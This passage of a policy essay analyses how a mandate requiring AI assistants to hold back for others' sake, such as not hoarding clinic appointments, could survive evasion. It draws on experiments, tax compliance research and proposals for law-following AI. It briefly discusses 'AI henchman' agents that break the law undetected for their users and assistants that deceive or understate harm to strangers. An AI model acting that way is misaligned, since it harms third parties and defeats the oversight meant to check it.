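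Schmelz and Bowles suggest that citizens may also see enforcement of a law as evidence that others would not comply willingly. Anna might take the ban on hoarding to confirm that everybody hoards. Voting a law down could also do harm. Tyran and Feld's students contributed less after rejecting a law than other students did when there had never been one, although the difference was not statistically significant.

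An experiment cited in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) gives better support to the assurance argument. Players contributed more to a common project when they knew that free riders would be punished, even if they themselves were exempt. The exempt players had no punishment to fear, so they must have been responding to what they expected of the others. The paper also cites evidence that people mind control less if they understand its purpose, such as preventing others from free riding.

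Mild laws can also be useful without a vote. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) found that legal sanctions partly replaced the penalties people imposed on one another, but compliance still rose and enforcement cost less. Patients at the clinic can't see who hoards, so a law there would have few informal penalties to replace.

### Whether opposition fades

Anna might object to the rule at first but stop minding once she had lived with it. Older East Germans, who grew up with compulsory vaccination and close surveillance, were less averse than older West Germans to every compulsory measure in Schmelz's 2020 survey except masks. Schmelz interprets this as a lasting effect of experience. But the two populations differed in many other ways, and living under a dictatorship for decades is very different from living with a booking rule.

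The evidence is weaker over shorter periods. Schmelz and Bowles surveyed 2,018 Germans three times between spring 2020 and May 2021. Opposition to compulsory vaccination rose from 29 to 43 per cent, then fell to 32 per cent, but Germany had no such mandate at the time, so people were responding to events and arguments rather than to living under one. In all three surveys, 16.5 per cent opposed compulsory vaccination, while 3.3 per cent opposed voluntary vaccination. Three-quarters of those who opposed compulsion every time had at some point been willing to have the vaccine voluntarily. In their later climate study, Schmelz and Bowles report no sign from two years of pandemic rules that exposure alone makes people much less averse to control.

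Beliefs about whether a measure works may matter more. In the climate study, people who believed a measure worked usually minded enforcement less, and those who thought masks and travel limits worked were more willing to accept them when they were compulsory. Schmelz and Bowles warn that opponents may talk themselves into thinking a measure is useless, so beliefs may partly result from attitudes. Still, a clinic could show patients within months that waits had fallen from 20 days to 13, whereas people can't see how heating their own home less affects the climate. Opposition to a one-slot rule could therefore plausibly fade faster than opposition to climate rules, though this is untested.

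The timing of a mandate may matter too. By mid-2021, most Germans who were willing to be vaccinated already had been, and Schmelz and Bowles estimate that a mandate at that point would have changed the attitudes of the rest very little. With assistants, a government would find it harder to wait until the willing had adopted them, because many of those people are waiting for everyone else.

### When the software does the cooperating

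Everyone in these studies had to do something themselves or imagine doing it. The students decided how much to contribute or whether to cooperate, and survey respondents thought about wearing a mask or turning down the heating. A patient with a restrained assistant just asks for an appointment and gets one. This difference could make r smaller or larger.

It could be smaller because Anna never has to obey an order, and nobody checks on her. In the climate survey, the best predictor of control aversion was the feeling that a measure restricted one's freedom, and she may not feel restricted by a limit she never notices. But if she asks for four slots and the assistant refuses, she will notice the restriction as clearly as she would a ban, and it will come from a product she thinks of as hers. Her resentment would probably depend on how often she asked for something the law forbade.

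It could be larger because she no longer contributes anything herself. Counting only appointments, as in the original dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 3 to Anna and being the only one to hoard is worth 4. Suppose she prefers restraint only because contributing gives her a warm glow worth more than 1. If she feels no such glow when software holds back for her, she is back in the dilemma and would want a loyal assistant even if nobody else were hoarding.

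Whether Anna stays willing depends on why she was a conditional cooperator. If she dislikes unequal outcomes, she can be satisfied that everyone has one slot, however that was arranged. If she wants to return other people's goodwill, Ben's compliance may mean little to her, because his assistant gave him no choice. Schmelz and Bowles build a similar idea into their model of vaccination, where people learn less about others' willingness from compulsory vaccinations than from voluntary ones, but they assumed this and did not measure it. Few people give regardless of what others do, which suggests that pleasure in giving is seldom the whole motive, so some of Anna's willingness would probably survive.

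Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to find out. In some groups, a program would make the cooperative choice for every player, either because the group had voted for it or because the experimenters had imposed it. Each player could then say how much she would pay to choose for herself again, knowing that the program would still choose for the others. If players offered more after imposition than after a vote, the difference would show how much they minded the compulsion itself.

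A built-in constraint might also affect what Anna does without her assistant. Schmelz describes *moral disengagement*, in which enforcement relieves people of the need to think about what they owe others. If Anna assumes the software has dealt with her obligations to the other patients, she may phone the clinic for a second slot and feel less guilty about it than before. This is conjecture, but if many users reasoned this way, the clinic could fill up again even though every assistant obeyed the law.

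## How much evasion a mandate can survive

Some people will evade any mandate on assistants, either by modifying a lawful assistant or by getting a loyal one from abroad. This evasion matters most to users who accepted the law because they expected everyone else to obey it. At the clinic, a little evasion hardly affects these users, but more of it can make them want to evade too, or leave them worse off than if there had never been a law.

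### Two thresholds at the clinic

With the assurance payoffs, a patient who complies gets 1 + 3x, where x is the share of patients who comply, and a patient who evades gets 2 + x. Before the law, everyone hoarded and got 2. Complying is better than evading when x is above one half, as before. A patient who complies is better off than with no law when 1 + 3x is greater than 2, or when x is above one third.

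| Compliance share (x) | Complying | Evading | No law | Position of a patient who complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2 | Has no reason to evade |
| 60% | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2 | Has no reason to evade |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2 | Gains from the law, but would gain more by evading |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2 | Is worse off than with no law |

When between one third and one half of patients comply, Anna has good reason to vote for the law and also to look for a way round it. Below one third, she would rather have no law than comply with this one. Evaders always do at least as well with the law as without it, because they get 2 + x, where x is the share of patients who comply, and would get 2 without it. When compliance is low, the people breaking the law therefore have more reason to want it kept in place than the people obeying it.

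The clinic's managers might not notice that anything was wrong, because patients would be better off on average. By the original payoffs, which count only appointments, the average over all patients is 2 + x. If 40 per cent comply, the average rises from 2 to 2.4, but the compliers get only 1.8, which is less than they would get if nobody complied.

Both thresholds are higher if Anna dislikes being compelled. If compulsion makes holding back worth 0.4 less to her, the first rises to 70 per cent, as before, and the second to about 47 per cent.

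The effort of evading has the opposite effect on the first threshold. Suppose Anna doesn't mind compulsion, but the effort of getting a loyal assistant would reduce its value to her by 0.4. Evading is then worth 1.6 + x, so she keeps complying as long as x is above 0.3. If 40 per cent comply, she keeps her restrained assistant and gets 2.2, but she would still prefer a loyal one, which would give her 2.4 if switching took no effort. A high compliance rate therefore doesn't prove that users are content, since some may comply only because evading is too much effort.

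In Sen's strict version of the assurance problem, holding back is best only if all the others hold back too, so a single known evader ends willing compliance. Even if each of a thousand patients had only a one in a thousand chance of evading, the chance that nobody evaded would be about 37 per cent. A mandate would have to rely on penalties from the start for tasks like buying the last concert ticket, where one loyal assistant can make everyone else's restraint pointless.

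Hammond discusses *quasi-magical thinking*, the psychologists Shafir and Tversky's term for acting as if one's own choice influenced other people's, without really believing that it does. Such thinking could keep some people cooperating after others have stopped. Suppose everyone who still complies thinks this way, and Anna feels that if she gave up, all the rest would too. She then compares 1 + 3x with the 2 she would get if everyone hoarded, and complies as long as x is above one third instead of one half. This is a theoretical possibility, and Hammond does not measure how many people think this way.

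### How compliance can unravel

So far every patient has had the same threshold. Suppose instead that patients fall into four groups, with these invented figures:

- 20 per cent always comply.
- 30 per cent comply if at least 60 per cent of all patients do.
- 30 per cent comply if at least 85 per cent do.
- 20 per cent evade unless penalties deter them.

When the law takes effect, everyone expects the others to obey it. If there are no penalties, only the last group evades, and compliance starts at 80 per cent. That is too low for the third group, so once its members find out, they evade too and compliance falls to 50 per cent. The second group then does the same, leaving only the 20 per cent who always comply. If penalties deter half of the last group, compliance starts at 90 per cent and nobody else has a reason to evade.

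| | No deterrence | Half the evaders deterred |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 90% |
| After patients learn the first figure | 50% | 90% |
| After patients learn the second figure | 20% | 90% |

The penalties directly change the behaviour of only 10 per cent of patients, but they raise final compliance by 70 percentage points. The other 60 points come from people who were willing to comply once they saw that enough others would. This is the assurance argument's best case for punishment, and it fits the experiment in which players exempt from punishment contributed more once they knew that free riders would be punished.

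A small difference in deterrence can decide whether compliance holds. Deterring a quarter of the evaders would bring compliance to 85 per cent, which is just enough for everyone else to keep complying. Deterring a fifth of them would bring it to 84 per cent, and it would then fall to 54 and finally to 24. Real thresholds are probably spread out more evenly, which could slow the decline or stop it partway. But a regulator who saw 84 per cent compliance soon after the law took effect could easily mistake it for success.

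Restoring compliance would be much harder than keeping it. If the state waited until compliance had fallen to 20 per cent and then deterred half of the evaders, compliance would rise only to 30 per cent. Deterring all of them would raise it to 40 per cent, still too low to bring back the second group. The same penalties can therefore have very different results, depending on what patients expect when the penalties begin.

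*Social dynamics in tax compliance* (Morreale, Mittone and Casal, 2026) found a similar asymmetry across successive groups of taxpayers. When the first group faced few audits and learned to evade, the next group also evaded, even under much stricter enforcement. When the first group had learned to comply, the next group also complied under fewer audits, but this effect was weaker. It would therefore be risky to introduce a mandate on assistants without enforcement and add penalties only if they proved necessary.

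The invented figures may also overstate the size of the first group, since unconditional givers are rare in contribution games. More people might obey a law unconditionally, because many think they should obey the law simply because it is the law, but it is hard to know how many would keep obeying once most of their neighbours had stopped.

### The decline of cooperation in repeated games

The students who filled in the contribution table in Zurich in 2001 played the game only once. In *Social preferences, beliefs and the dynamics of free riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) gave the same table to 140 new students, who also played ten ordinary rounds of the game. The experimenters reshuffled the groups of four after every round. Each student guessed the other members' average contribution before learning it, and earned a little extra for a good guess.

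Fischbacher and Gächter classified 55 per cent of the students as conditional cooperators and 23 per cent as free riders. Another 12 per cent matched the others up to a point and then gave less, and 10 per cent fitted none of these types. The average contribution was about 8 of the 20 tokens in the first round and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens a round, with declines in all six sessions. By the end, according to Fischbacher and Gächter, students of every type were behaving like people who cared only about money.

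They wanted to know whether the free riders had caused this, or whether the students had simply grown more pessimistic. Each student's guess turned out to be roughly a weighted average of her previous guess and what she had just seen the others give:

new guess = 0.57 × previous guess + 0.42 × what the others gave + 0.12

Someone who expected 10 tokens and saw 6 would expect about 8.3 the next time. If everyone updated their guesses like this and gave exactly what they expected the others to give, contributions would hardly change over ten rounds. So people lowered their guesses because contributions were already falling.

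The decline started because most conditional cooperators give less than they expect from others. Averaged over all the tables, a student's contribution was about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 times what the others gave. If four people with this rule began at 8 tokens each and always expected the last round's average, they would give 4.4, then 2.8, and eventually settle at about 1.7. Cooperation nearly disappears even though none of them is a free rider. In simulations, replacing the students' different tables with one average table made little difference until the last few rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders only speed up a decline that would happen anyway.

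A one-slot rule would prevent this particular kind of decline. A student could give a little less each round and still feel cooperative, but an assistant either holds one slot or breaks the law. A patient who wants slightly more than her share has to choose between obeying the rule and evading it, and she may well obey. The laboratory result is more worrying for a rule that allows degrees, such as a general weight w on other people's interests, because users could gradually lower that weight.

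Patients also know less than the students, who learned their group's total after every round. Anna can't see how many slots other people hold, so evasion could spread for a long time before she reacted to it. She might also react to a rumour when hardly anyone was evading.

A decline doesn't have to be permanent, either. Fischbacher and Gächter cite an experiment by Andreoni in which cooperation recovered when the game was restarted, which would not have happened if people had simply learned that free riding pays. A government might similarly revive a failing mandate by relaunching it on an announced date, with new inspections, to give everyone a reason to expect a fresh start. Whether the recovery lasted would depend on whether the inspections worked.

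Fischbacher and Gächter think some further mechanism is necessary to sustain cooperation, such as punishment, rewards, communication or well-designed institutions. How much punishment helps depends on how far it changes people's choices. Tyran and Feld's severe penalty secured almost full contributions even when the experimenters imposed it. But Dal Bó and colleagues' fine was only just large enough to create an assurance game, and cooperation fell over time when the computer imposed it. A fine at the clinic that only just created an assurance game might fail the same way, because a few evaders would be enough to make the others doubt one another.

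### Taxpayers who think that others cheat

Income tax is a closer comparison than a game with tokens, since it is compulsory, millions of people pay it, and few of them can see what others pay. *Taxation and Conditional Cooperation* (Frey and Torgler, 2004) used a survey of 30 European countries from around 2000, with at least a thousand people in each. Respondents said whether cheating on tax could ever be justified, and estimated how many of their compatriots cheated when they had the chance, on a four-step scale from almost none to almost all.

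For each step up this scale, the share of people who said cheating was never justified fell by 7.4 percentage points. Frey and Torgler controlled for age, sex, education, marital status, employment, churchgoing and region. Also controlling for trust in parliament or the courts made little difference. The fall was about 10 points in Western Europe and between 4 and 5 in Eastern Europe. In 27 of the 30 countries, people who thought cheating was common were more tolerant of it.

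This is what one would expect if people comply because others do, but people who cheat, or would like to, may also assume that everybody else does the same, or find it comforting to think so. Frey and Torgler acknowledged that their survey could not show which caused which, because it questioned each person only once. The published article, *Tax morale and conditional cooperation* (2007), reports that the correlation held up in tests for this problem. But such tests rely on their own assumptions, and the survey measured what people said about cheating, not whether they paid their taxes.

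Experiments can test causation by controlling what people learn about others. *Why should I comply with taxes if others don't?* (Etchart-Vincent, Ratto and Taugourdeau, 2026) found that such information changed the income participants reported by an average of 15 to 30 per cent of their total income. Participants moved towards the others' average behaviour, although Etchart-Vincent and colleagues noted in the 2024 version of the study that a minority preferred to do the opposite. If patients also move towards the average, learning that most people comply should lead some evaders to comply again, as well as keep compliers from evading.

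Other results suggest that information affects only some people. Frey and Torgler describe a field study by Frey and Meier at the University of Zurich, where students could give to two funds for their fellow students. Students who had never given did not change their behaviour when they learned what others did, and undecided students reacted most. Hearing that few others gave did not reduce contributions, and may have raised them slightly. Perhaps some students thought the funds needed their money more if few others were giving.

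The largest body of evidence on real taxpayers comes from letters and other messages that tax authorities send to randomly chosen people. Antinyan and Asatryan (2024), in *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, combined 218 estimates from 44 papers. About a quarter of taxpayers complied if they received no message at all. The other figures show how much each kind of message added:

| Message | Effect on the share who complied |
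|---|---|
| A neutral reminder | +2.7 percentage points |
| A moral or other non-threatening message, beyond the reminder | +1.4 points |
| A warning about audits or penalties, beyond the reminder | +3.2 points |

Some of the moral messages told people that most others paid, for example that nine out of ten paid on time. When Antinyan and Asatryan compared messages within the same studies, those about other people paying did about as well as appeals to duty or to public services, but raised compliance by 2.3 points less than warnings did. Even these small effects may be exaggerated, because researchers appear to have selectively reported their more favourable results.

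These trials show that telling people others comply is a poor way to recover unpaid taxes. They are much weaker evidence about whether visible evasion would cause willing taxpayers to stop paying. The assurance argument implies that conditional cooperators should respond strongly to learning that others comply, but more than half of the estimates came from people who were already late with their taxes. Conditional cooperators would mostly have paid on time, so the late payers may be more like the clinic's last group, who evade unless penalties deter them. Antinyan and Asatryan also suggest that a letter may change what people believe about audits more easily than what they believe about other taxpayers.

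On the most cautious reading of this evidence, other people's evasion makes some people more willing to evade, but nobody knows how large the effect would be for assistants. In the unravelling example, each patient stops complying altogether once compliance falls below her threshold. Real users would probably react less sharply, and some would not react at all.

### Actual and believed evasion

Patients respond only to evasion they know about or suspect. Suppose there are no penalties in the unravelling example, and 80 per cent comply, but everyone believes that 90 per cent do. The third group keeps complying because it thinks enough others are, and compliance remains at 80 per cent. If an official report then published the true figure, the third group would stop complying and the collapse would begin.

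The opposite mistake, underestimating compliance, can ruin a mandate that would otherwise work. Suppose penalties deter half the evaders and 90 per cent comply, but patients come to believe that only 50 per cent do. Both groups of conditional cooperators then give up, and compliance falls to 30 per cent. Andre and colleagues found that people tend to underestimate how many others cooperate, so this mistake may be the more common one. If so, an honest survey would usually help.

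If a government published the figures only when they were good, patients would have reason to distrust it whenever it published nothing. If a journalist then discovered the true rate, patients might not believe the next official figure even if it were accurate. It would be safer to raise compliance through penalties first, so that the government could publish whatever it found without much risk.

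News about individual offenders is harder to judge than a published rate. Blaufus and colleagues (2016) point out that publishing tax information could deter evasion by shaming evaders, or encourage it by destroying the impression that everyone pays. In the University of Montpellier's *I love you, but I don't! Our complicated relationship with taxes*, a researcher describes experiments carried out with Aurélie Bonein in which people committed more fraud after learning of others' offences.

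A single case can reasonably change someone's mind if it comes from her own surroundings. Suppose Anna thinks it equally likely that 10 per cent or 60 per cent of patients evade, so she expects 65 per cent to comply and complies herself. She then learns by chance that her neighbour has an illegal assistant. This is six times as likely if the higher figure is right, so she raises its probability to 6/7. Her estimate of compliance falls to 47 per cent, and with the assurance payoffs she would do better to evade.

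A newspaper story about the same neighbour should affect her much less. Reporters look for offenders and would find one whether 10 or 60 per cent of patients were evading, so she learns little from the story about which figure is right. But people may not allow for this, and a vivid story about one evader could influence them as much as a case they came across by chance. A regulator could reduce the damage by reporting how many assistants it tested at random and how many complied, along with the names or number of offenders.

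A prosecution can deter some evaders and still lower compliance overall. Suppose a widely reported trial deters half the evaders at the clinic, which would raise compliance from 80 to 90 per cent if everyone else behaved as before. But the reports also lead the third group to believe that only 80 per cent comply, so its members stop complying. Compliance then settles at 60 per cent, which is 20 points lower than before the trial and just enough to keep the second group complying.

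It may also matter who breaks the law. In a theoretical model of tax evasion, Traxler distinguishes "morale leaders", whose behaviour other taxpayers take as a guide, from followers, who comply if the leaders do. Evasion by the leaders weakens the norm for everyone, so he considers it crucial to enforce compliance among them. Patients at the clinic might forgive a stranger's illegal assistant but lose faith in the law if one of the doctors or the minister who introduced it had one. Inspectors with limited time could start with such people, although exposing a scandal might do more harm in the short run than leaving it hidden.

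## Writing and enforcing a mandate on AI assistants

Willing patients may give up if too many others evade the mandate, so a government has to keep evasion low and be able to show that it has. That requires a law whose violations an inspector can recognise.

### Rules an inspector can test

A ban on holding spare appointments is easy to test. An inspector can set up a dummy clinic, ask an assistant for the most convenient time it can get, and count the bookings. If the assistant books spare appointments in one request out of a hundred, 300 test requests have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it. A ban on lying to third parties takes more work to test, but inspectors can set up situations where they already know the facts. For example, they could have the assistant sell a used car with a known fault and see what it tells a buyer who asks about faults.

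A duty to give other people's interests a weight of w is much harder to test. Suppose the law sets w at ½, and an action would make Anna gain 4 and strangers lose 10. Her assistant should refuse, because 4 is less than 5. But if it estimates the strangers' loss at 7, it goes ahead, because 4 is more than 3.5. The assistant has applied the legal weight correctly, but its low estimate has the same effect as reducing the weight to 0.35. Providers competing for users would have good reason to let their assistants underestimate such losses, and in most real cases nobody knows the true loss well enough to prove the estimates wrong.

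Lawmakers could avoid specifying numbers by requiring "reasonable" consideration for others, as negligence law does with people. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a problem with this standard. Jurors deciding whether someone was negligent in not taking a precaution give much more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness, and language models share this tendency. A juror or a model might therefore find hoarding reasonable while nearly every assistant does it, and would find it unreasonable only once most assistants held back. The standard could help preserve restraint that was already common, but it would do little to make restraint common in the first place.

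Some workshop participants suggested going further and giving AI systems fiduciary duties, like those a trustee owes, to a wide set of people, possibly including the general public. The AI would have to balance these duties against one another. This comes close to a legal duty to consider other people, but an inspector would have the same trouble with it as with the weight w.

Specific rules have drawbacks too. "One appointment per complaint" becomes unclear when a patient has a rash and a fever that may share a cause. Each provider would have to decide, for all its users at once, whether its assistant should follow the rule's wording or its purpose in such cases. A list of bans would also miss any kind of hoarding that nobody had thought of. But Anna needs to know that other people are complying, and she could learn more about that from a few bans that inspectors can test than from a broad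 duty whose breach nobody could demonstrate.

### Assistants that obey the law

A government could also rely on ordinary law and require assistants to obey it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, especially in high-stakes work. A law-following agent is loyal to its principal, but it refuses illegal orders and will not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The paper contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its principal when it expects to get away with it. Russell's robot that steals undetectably is a henchman, and the paper suggests there may be a market for such agents.

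They prefer law to morality as a constraint on AI for reasons that also favour testable rules. Democratic legislatures make laws, and people largely agree on where to find them. Laws are usually clearer than moral principles about what they require, and courts can settle disputes about what a law means, while no court exists to settle moral disagreements such as how much people owe a stranger.

However, a perfectly law-following assistant would still hoard appointments for Anna, since that is legal in the example. The proposal does suggest a simpler way to write a mandate. A legislature could ban everyone from hoarding appointments, and law-following assistants would obey without a rule of their own. Unlike a rule for assistants alone, the ban would also apply to a patient who phoned for extra slots herself.

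O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government, where officials' legal immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent. They are unsure when the law should require private users' agents to be law-following, and which laws any agent should have to follow. They say it matters much more that agents avoid murder than that they avoid jaywalking. A booking rule is closer in importance to a law against jaywalking.

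The workshop discussed an objection relevant to strain, that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Anna might support the one-slot rule and still expect some leeway in the week her child is ill. An assistant that never gave her any could turn her against a rule she would otherwise have kept. But if it could make exceptions, inspectors would find it harder to decide what counts as a breach, and users would learn which excuses work. The assistant might also treat people unequally. The workshop report warns that an AI could learn to refuse men requests that it grants to women, because it associates men with lawbreaking.

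Assistants also have to comply when no one is inspecting them. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) critically examines the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues and separates its technical feasibility from its legal basis. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that unlawful behaviour may become harder to detect as AI agents become more capable of deception. Counting bookings at real clinics would be a useful check on the results from dummy ones.

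### Germany's rule for driverless cars

Germany has already written a uniform ethical rule for machines, in its 2021 act on autonomous driving. The federal government explained in its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, that it wanted to move driverless vehicles from trials to regular operation, at first in fixed areas. The act requires each vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

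- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If some harm is unavoidable, it must give the protection of human life the highest priority.
- If harm to human life is unavoidable, it must not weight people by personal characteristics.

The details are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a transport ministry decree that parliament amended in May 2026. Under the decree as first adopted, if a car can avoid endangering its occupants' lives only by endangering someone else's, it must not put the other person's protection below that of its occupants. This became known as the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

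When lives are at stake, then, a German car may not give people outside it a weight w below 1. This requirement is stricter than most people would accept from an assistant, but it applies only in rare emergencies. It is also less demanding than Gogoll and Müller's rule of minimising harm, because the German act neither requires nor forbids a car to kill one person to save several. An official ethics commission could not agree on this question, and the legislature did not settle it. Lawmakers writing a mandate for assistants could do the same, by banning the conduct nearly everyone condemns and leaving the rest to users.

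The Bundestag's research service wrote in 2026 that Germany is an international pioneer in legislating for automated driving. But the German rule is much easier to enforce than a mandate on assistants would be. A driverless car is large and needs official approval before it can operate on a public road, whereas people could get around a mandate on assistants by downloading one that gives less weight to others.

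### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, which most assistants run on. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers must document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety, but these would be very unlikely to include minor harms like a few wasted appointments.

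The Act also bans manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm. According to the report on the Cambridge workshop, the Commission's guidelines apply this ban even if an AI system manipulates people without any human intending it to. The ban gives someone negotiating with Anna's assistant some protection against the worst kinds of pressure, but none against hard bargaining.

In the United States, people can generally cancel a contract if they agreed to it because of a fraudulent or material misrepresentation, so a buyer deceived by an assistant might have a remedy. That would not help patients who wait longer. American negligence law also imposes no general duty to avoid causing strangers purely economic loss.

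No law in force in the EU, Germany or the United States appears to require an AI assistant to weigh other people's interests against its user's in everyday tasks. A German rule comes closest, but it covers only cars. Existing law forbids particular harms, so a mandate with a few specific bans would extend that approach, while a general duty to weigh other people's interests would be new.

### Who could evade a mandate

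A user could evade a mandate by altering a lawful assistant, using a provider in a country that has no such mandate, or running an *open-weight model*. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable equipment can run and modify it.

Riedl and Desai say that talking a model out of its training is becoming harder, and providers can repair their products when users manage it. A government may be able to block a foreign provider or its payments. With an open-weight model, there may be no company between the user and the software, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

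Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of overall capability was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists newer findings on particular skills, where the gap was six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

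Open-weight models lag by a few months, which gives a mandate almost no protection when the task is booking appointments. As Kolt describes, OpenAI's first agent could already make restaurant reservations when it came out in January 2025, so open-weight models have had ample time to catch up. The lag matters more when assistants compete directly. A landlord who used an open-weight model to drive a harder bargain might be outnegotiated by her tenants' lawful assistants. That risk would discourage some evasion, but only while the lag lasted.

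Running such a model takes hardware and some technical skill, which most patients at the clinic probably lack or would not bother to acquire. But one skilled person could turn the model into a ready-made assistant and sell it to thousands of others. How many people evaded the law would therefore depend mainly on whether anyone could sell unlawful assistants openly.

### Diesel pickups without emission controls

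People sometimes disable devices that protect others. In the United States, for example, diesel pickups have controls that reduce the exhaust pollution other people breathe, but some owners have them removed to get more power, use less fuel or avoid expensive repairs.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in its 2020 report *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade, roughly 15 per cent of those originally certified with such controls. The agency estimated that this affected air quality as much as adding more than 9 million trucks with working controls, or about 16 for each altered truck.

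Under the assurance payoffs, 85 per cent compliance at the clinic would be enough to reassure Anna. But the trucks show that a small minority can do a great deal of harm to third parties.

Removing emissions controls from vehicles was already illegal in the US when the Environmental Protection Agency made it a national enforcement priority from 2020 to 2023. The agency mostly pursued companies that made, sold or installed the equipment for doing so, since they were easier to find than individual drivers. In January 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, though civil penalties remained possible. Enforcement of a mandate on assistants could weaken in the same way after a change of government. People who comply only if others do would then expect more evasion, and some might stop complying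 before evasion had increased.

Altering a truck takes parts and a garage, while software costs almost nothing to copy, so a mandate on assistants would be easier to evade. But some people would also have less reason to evade it. A truck owner who wants more power wants it however clean other people's trucks are, whereas a patient with the assurance ranking has no use for a loyal assistant once enough others hold back.

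### Duties on providers and users

O'Keefe and colleagues write that the law could place duties on those who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. They point out that developers are far fewer than ordinary users and can more easily bear the cost of complying with rules in advance. A regulator could therefore concentrate on testing the best-known assistants and fining providers whose assistants fail.

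Lawsuits would be a poor substitute for a regulator, since patients would rarely know whom to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues add that some companies would be unable to pay damages. Insurance might not help much either. Participants at the workshop noted that insurers do not seem to have improved practices in cybersecurity, a comparable field.

A law that applies to users could cover people who run open-weight models, whom a law that applies only to providers would miss. But to find an illegal assistant directly, officials would have to examine what people run on their own devices, which may also hold their mail and medical records. That is too intrusive a way to stop someone from holding a spare appointment. It would be better to penalise hoarding appointments, because the clinic can see four bookings in Anna's name without knowing what software made them.

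For negotiations, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no search of anyone's device. If an AI henchman draws someone into a disadvantageous contract, the law could let that person cancel it. Anyone who evaded the mandate would then risk losing what their unlawful assistant had won. The remedy would not help with appointments, since the clinic may be content with Anna's bookings.

### Certification and small developers

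A stricter law would require every assistant to pass the regulator's tests before it could be sold. O'Keefe and colleagues favour something like this for high-stakes government work. They are undecided about private companies, because a badly designed approval system could seriously restrict innovation and personal liberty. A milder alternative would have developers publish which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably they follow them.

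Testing also costs a small company more per customer. If it cost $500,000 to certify an assistant, a provider with 10 million users would pay 5 cents per user, and one with 5,000 users would pay $100. Voluntary safeguards can favour large companies in the same way. Riedl and Desai describe how eBay spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, including work against counterfeit goods, which helped it win a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. Few small marketplaces could afford that. A government could pay for the tests itself. It could also exempt small developers, but then people who wanted an assistant loyal only to them could turn to an exempt developer.

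### Refusal by clinics and other services

Clinics, shops and ticket sellers could refuse to deal with uncertified assistants. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents might do the same by requiring other agents to present an ID showing they had passed a test of law-following. An open-weight or foreign assistant without such an ID might still work, but it could not book anything through a service that refused it.

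Not every clinic would have to take part. Suppose Anna has the original dilemma payoffs, so hoarding gains her 1 wherever a clinic accepts her uncertified assistant. Where a clinic refuses it, she has to phone for a single slot, which costs her ½ in time and trouble. If a share c of clinics refuse, her average gain from evasion is

(1 − c) − ½c = 1 − 1.5c

If more than two thirds of clinics refused loyal assistants, she would do better with a certified one. But she could also keep both, and use the loyal one only at clinics that didn't check. Her gain would be 1 − c, where c is the share of clinics that refuse, so she would gain something until every clinic refused. Refusal therefore reliably protects the services that check, but protects the others much less.

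How much privacy users lose depends on what the certificate has to prove. It can show that an assistant is an approved, unaltered product without revealing who the user is. But Anna could use four certified assistants from different companies and have each book one slot. Stopping her would require a shared record of her bookings, or an ID that followed her from one service to the next. Either would create a central trail of her medical appointments. A clinic could limit the loss of privacy by checking only its own bookings, but it would miss patients who spread theirs over several clinics.

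O'Keefe and colleagues mention a more drastic option, chips that run only certified agents. These could enforce the mandate on open-weight models, but they would make a person's use of a computer depend on official approval, which is hard to justify for a rule about bookings.

| Means | Whom it reaches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers | Users of well-known products | Open-weight and many foreign assistants | Testing |
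| Duties on users | Anyone whose evasion comes to light | Hidden evasion | Intrusion, if officials search devices |
| Certification before sale | New products from lawful sellers | Later alterations and unlawful sellers | Delay, and a heavier burden on small developers |
| Refusal by services | Uncertified assistants of every kind | Services that do not check | Identification of users |

Duties on providers and a ban on selling unlawful assistants might well be enough for clinic appointments. Most patients gain little by hoarding appointments, so many would not get an unlawful assistant if doing so took even modest effort, and patients willing to comply can tolerate a fair number of evaders. Concert tickets need checks at the point of sale, because a few evaders can defeat everyone else's restraint. A ticket seller could achieve most of the same result without a mandate by limiting each buyer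 to two seats and verifying names, although every buyer would have to give up some privacy.
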